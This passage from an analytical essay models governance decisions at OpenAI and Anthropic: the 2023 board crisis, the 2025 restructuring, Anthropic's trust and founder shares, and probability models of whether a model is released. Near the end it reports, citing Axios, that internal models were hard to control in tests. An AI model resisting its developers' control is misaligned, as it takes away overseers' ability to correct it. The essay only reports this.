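which means that q is below 60%. On Friday, q may have seemed small. By Monday most of the staff had signed the letter and Microsoft had offered them somewhere to go, so q was probably well above 60%. The directors' votes and their opinion of Altman could have stayed the same while their decision reversed.

The documents released since suggest that the directors misjudged q. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the old board didn't expect its decision to destabilize OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer, but hadn't expected strong feelings either way. WilmerHale also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A forecaster who had modeled the board as a safety regulator would have been right about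 its power to remove Altman but apparently wrong about the reason.

| Method | Altman's removal | His return |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of dismissal | About 3% a year, or 0.06% in any given week | No figure, because the studies don't track reinstatements |
| Count of directors' votes | Possible if all four agree | Unlikely, since three of the four directors can keep him out |
| Model with staff and investors | Likely only if directors expect the staff to stay | Likely once the threat to leave is credible |

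The third method can explain both events only if the directors' mistaken beliefs are included as an input. In the model, they would probably not have removed Altman if they had foreseen the staff's reaction. The method also needs the directors' preferences to be right. By Sutskever's account, Toner said that weekend that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. In the model, a director who valued the company's destruction at 5 instead of 0 would have kept Altman out however many people threatened to leave.

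The directors' votes still gave them leverage in the negotiations. Altman and Brockman at first stayed off the new board, Altman accepted an investigation, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. A forecaster who predicted only that "Altman wins" would have missed these concessions.

Like the Rytr reversal, this is a single case that people discuss because it was unusual, so nobody can estimate from it how often employees' threats overturn a board's decision. But even without the later testimony, an outside forecaster could have taken into account in advance that OpenAI depended on a few hundred specialists whom rivals were eager to hire, and that its largest investor also supplied its computing power.

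### Who decides at OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a *public benefit corporation*. Directors of this type of company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

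The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan and obtained several commitments. Under the terms published that month, the powers divided as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the company's directors | The foundation's board |
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | The company's board |
| Halting the release of a model on safety grounds | The foundation's safety and security committee |

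Shareholders with almost three-quarters of the company therefore couldn't choose its directors, so a forecaster who looked only at ownership would overrate Microsoft's formal power. Looking only at the foundation's rights would repeat the mistake of 2023, because it overlooks that employees can leave. By 2025 their shares were worth far more than two years earlier, so they had even more reason to resist a decision that might reduce the price.

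The two boards also had nearly the same members when the new structure began. Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The foundation was therefore unlikely to overrule the company's directors. The terms called for more separation later, and a change in the overlap between the boards could matter more than a change in either board's size.

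The restructuring also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. A process model could include this rule by giving profits a weight of zero in those decisions. Directors may not follow the rule when a delay would cost billions, and their votes aren't public.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

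Anthropic divides control among more groups. It closed its initial public offering on November 20, 2026, after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in total. The buyers got one vote per share but almost no influence.

The first controlling body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to go public, the trust holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic noted when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, had joined them.

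The trust got this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, explained that the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. A process forecaster could therefore have predicted a change of control years ahead without knowing who the future directors would be, although nothing in the board's earlier decisions would have indicated it.

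The second body is a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. It holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other questions, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, the seven founders' ordinary shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, by the filing's figures. Dario Amodei reportedly owned only about 2% before the offering (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*), so without the Class F share investors could have outvoted him easily.

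*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes the trust's share of the board, which is more than 50%, from the founders' 50.1% share of the vote. The table shows who controls each decision and what would change a forecast of it.

| Decision | Who controls it | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing most directors | The trust | New trustees, or an amendment to the trust's powers |
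| Choosing the other directors, and most shareholder votes | The founders | A deadlock among them, or the departure of at least five |
| Choosing the chief executive | The board | A vacancy or a new director |
| Strategy, products and releases | The chief executive and other managers | A new chief executive |
| Certain limited matters | Employees vote too, through Class E shares | A dispute between the founders and the trust |

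Investors have no influence while the founders agree, but they would decide the outcome if the founders deadlocked. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the ordinary shareholders. For example, if 60% of the ordinary shareholders' votes support a proposal that divides the founders, the Class F votes also split 60–40 and the proposal passes.

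The Class F share disappears if the founders' holding company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of at least five departures within five years would be about 0.8%. But founders could leave together after a quarrel, so the true chance may be much higher. After the share disappears, the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Investors could then only gradually replace the directors they elect.

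### When a majority of seats is not a majority of votes

In early October 2026, before the offering, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter, notes that one of those four had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei, the chief executive. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so if the trust's three directors had opposed Amodei on a product launch and the other two had supported him, he would have won.

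Filling the vacancy with someone who shared the trust directors' view would have turned that result into a 4–3 defeat. The vacancy didn't change the formal rules, much as the US labor board's custom had no effect until seats became empty. The tie-break doesn't apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest, so it wouldn't have helped Amodei in a vote on his own dismissal.

The trust acts slowly even when all its seats are filled. Popular AI reports that it has no authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees choose directors, who choose and oversee the chief executive. Managers make the product decisions. The trustees also elect their own successors, for one-year terms. Two of the four serving in October 2026 had joined since June, and the fifth seat was empty. These changes may eventually affect which models Anthropic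 releases, but probably not immediately.

The trust may not have final authority in a serious dispute either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, Anthropic's employees would have a formal right to some of the power that OpenAI's staff had only because they could leave. To predict whether the trust's directors would dismiss Amodei, a forecaster would have to consider whether they wanted to, whether the founders and employees would then act against the trust, and how many people might quit.

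Anthropic's own record is of almost no use for estimating how often its chief executive will be dismissed. Amodei has held the job since the company was founded in 2021, and five years without a dismissal are compatible at the 95% level with any annual rate up to 45%. The 3% rate from large US companies is a better starting point, but none of the companies in Jenter and Lewellen's sample had a trust like Anthropic's.

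### Releasing or holding back a model

Both companies decide whether to release a new model much more often than whether to fire a chief executive. They have released nearly every major model they announced, but this rate is less useful for forecasting than it seems, because outsiders mostly learn of a model when it comes out. The rate leaves out models that a company trained and never mentioned, just as a study of published standards leaves out failed drafts.

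The known exceptions were mostly delays or restrictions. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse, then published it in November. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organizations that could use it for defense. A forecaster therefore has to specify what counts as a release, because "available to someone outside the company" and "available to everyone by June" can have very different probabilities.

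For a process model, the best public evidence of the decision rule is each company's safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities are dangerous and what precautions they require. In a simplified version, a company releases any model below the danger threshold, and releases one above it only if the safeguards are good enough. If a is the chance that the model is above the threshold and s the chance that the company then judges its safeguards adequate,

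P(release) = (1 − a) + a × s.

With a = 0.7 and s = 0.9, the chance of release is 0.3 + 0.63 = 93%. Crossing a threshold does not by itself make the company likely to hold the model back. In May 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed its stricter protections against biological and other weapons. It applied those protections and released the model the same day. OpenAI did much the same that July with its ChatGPT agent.

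The companies write these rules themselves and can change them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred it from deploying a model whose risk was still above "medium" after safeguards. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but in the February 2026 version it dropped the promise to pause alone. Mowshowitz interprets the October 2026 filing as also meaning that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

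A forecaster can put these norm changes into the model because the companies published them. Suppose a company whose safeguards fall short will now release anyway half the time, because a rival has already done so. In the example above, the chance of release rises from 93% to 93% + 0.5 × 7% = 96.5%. The old rule, the new rule and a historical rate of around 95% all give almost the same forecast, so a forecaster would learn very little from the next few releases about which is right.

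The forecasts diverge as s falls. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. If every such model is above the threshold (a = 1) and the chance of adequate safeguards is 40% (s = 0.4), the original rule gives a 40% chance of release, and the looser rule gives 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. The historical rate is still about 95%.

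Employees' doubts aren't the same as s, because employees don't make the decision. Managers may be more optimistic, or may know of a fix. Some of the insiders who spoke to Axios thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Those statements are better evidence of what the deciders intend than employees' doubts are, though neither is a commitment.

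A correlational forecaster could also use the report, by comparing how common such complaints are before a model is held back and before one is released. If they were four times as common before a model is held back, a complaint would raise a 5% chance of holding back to 17%. But there are too few cases to estimate this ratio. Employees have raised concerns before many releases, and the complaints that reached the press may not be typical.

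The staff could also affect the decision directly. In 2023 about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave, in support of a chief executive who was expanding the business quickly. If employees who fear the new models made a similar threat, it would push toward caution, and a model of the decision that left out employees would overestimate the chance of release. The threat might be weaker this time, because Axios described a staff that disagreed about what to do.

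Commercial pressure discourages a long delay, but a company has options other than a full release. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Mowshowitz says the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A model could be valuable for that purpose even if customers never saw it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, so someone could correctly forecast that a model won't be released and still know little about the danger.

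The boards would probably become involved late, if at all, in a decision to release a model. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. KSL reports that two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board in October 2026. Anthropic's trust can only advise or change directors. There is no public example of either board overruling management and stopping a major model, and a forecaster can't tell whether that is because directors always agreed, managers anticipated their objections, or nobody asked the directors.

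That leaves a handful of known cases of restraint over seven years, under different boards and different versions of the rules. Suppose a company has released all of its last 20 major models. A standard cautious estimate adds one imaginary release and one imaginary refusal to the record, which puts the chance that the company releases its next model at 21/22, or 95%. If the company then holds that model back, the estimate falls only to 21/23, or 91%, even if the reason is a new policy that will apply to every later model.
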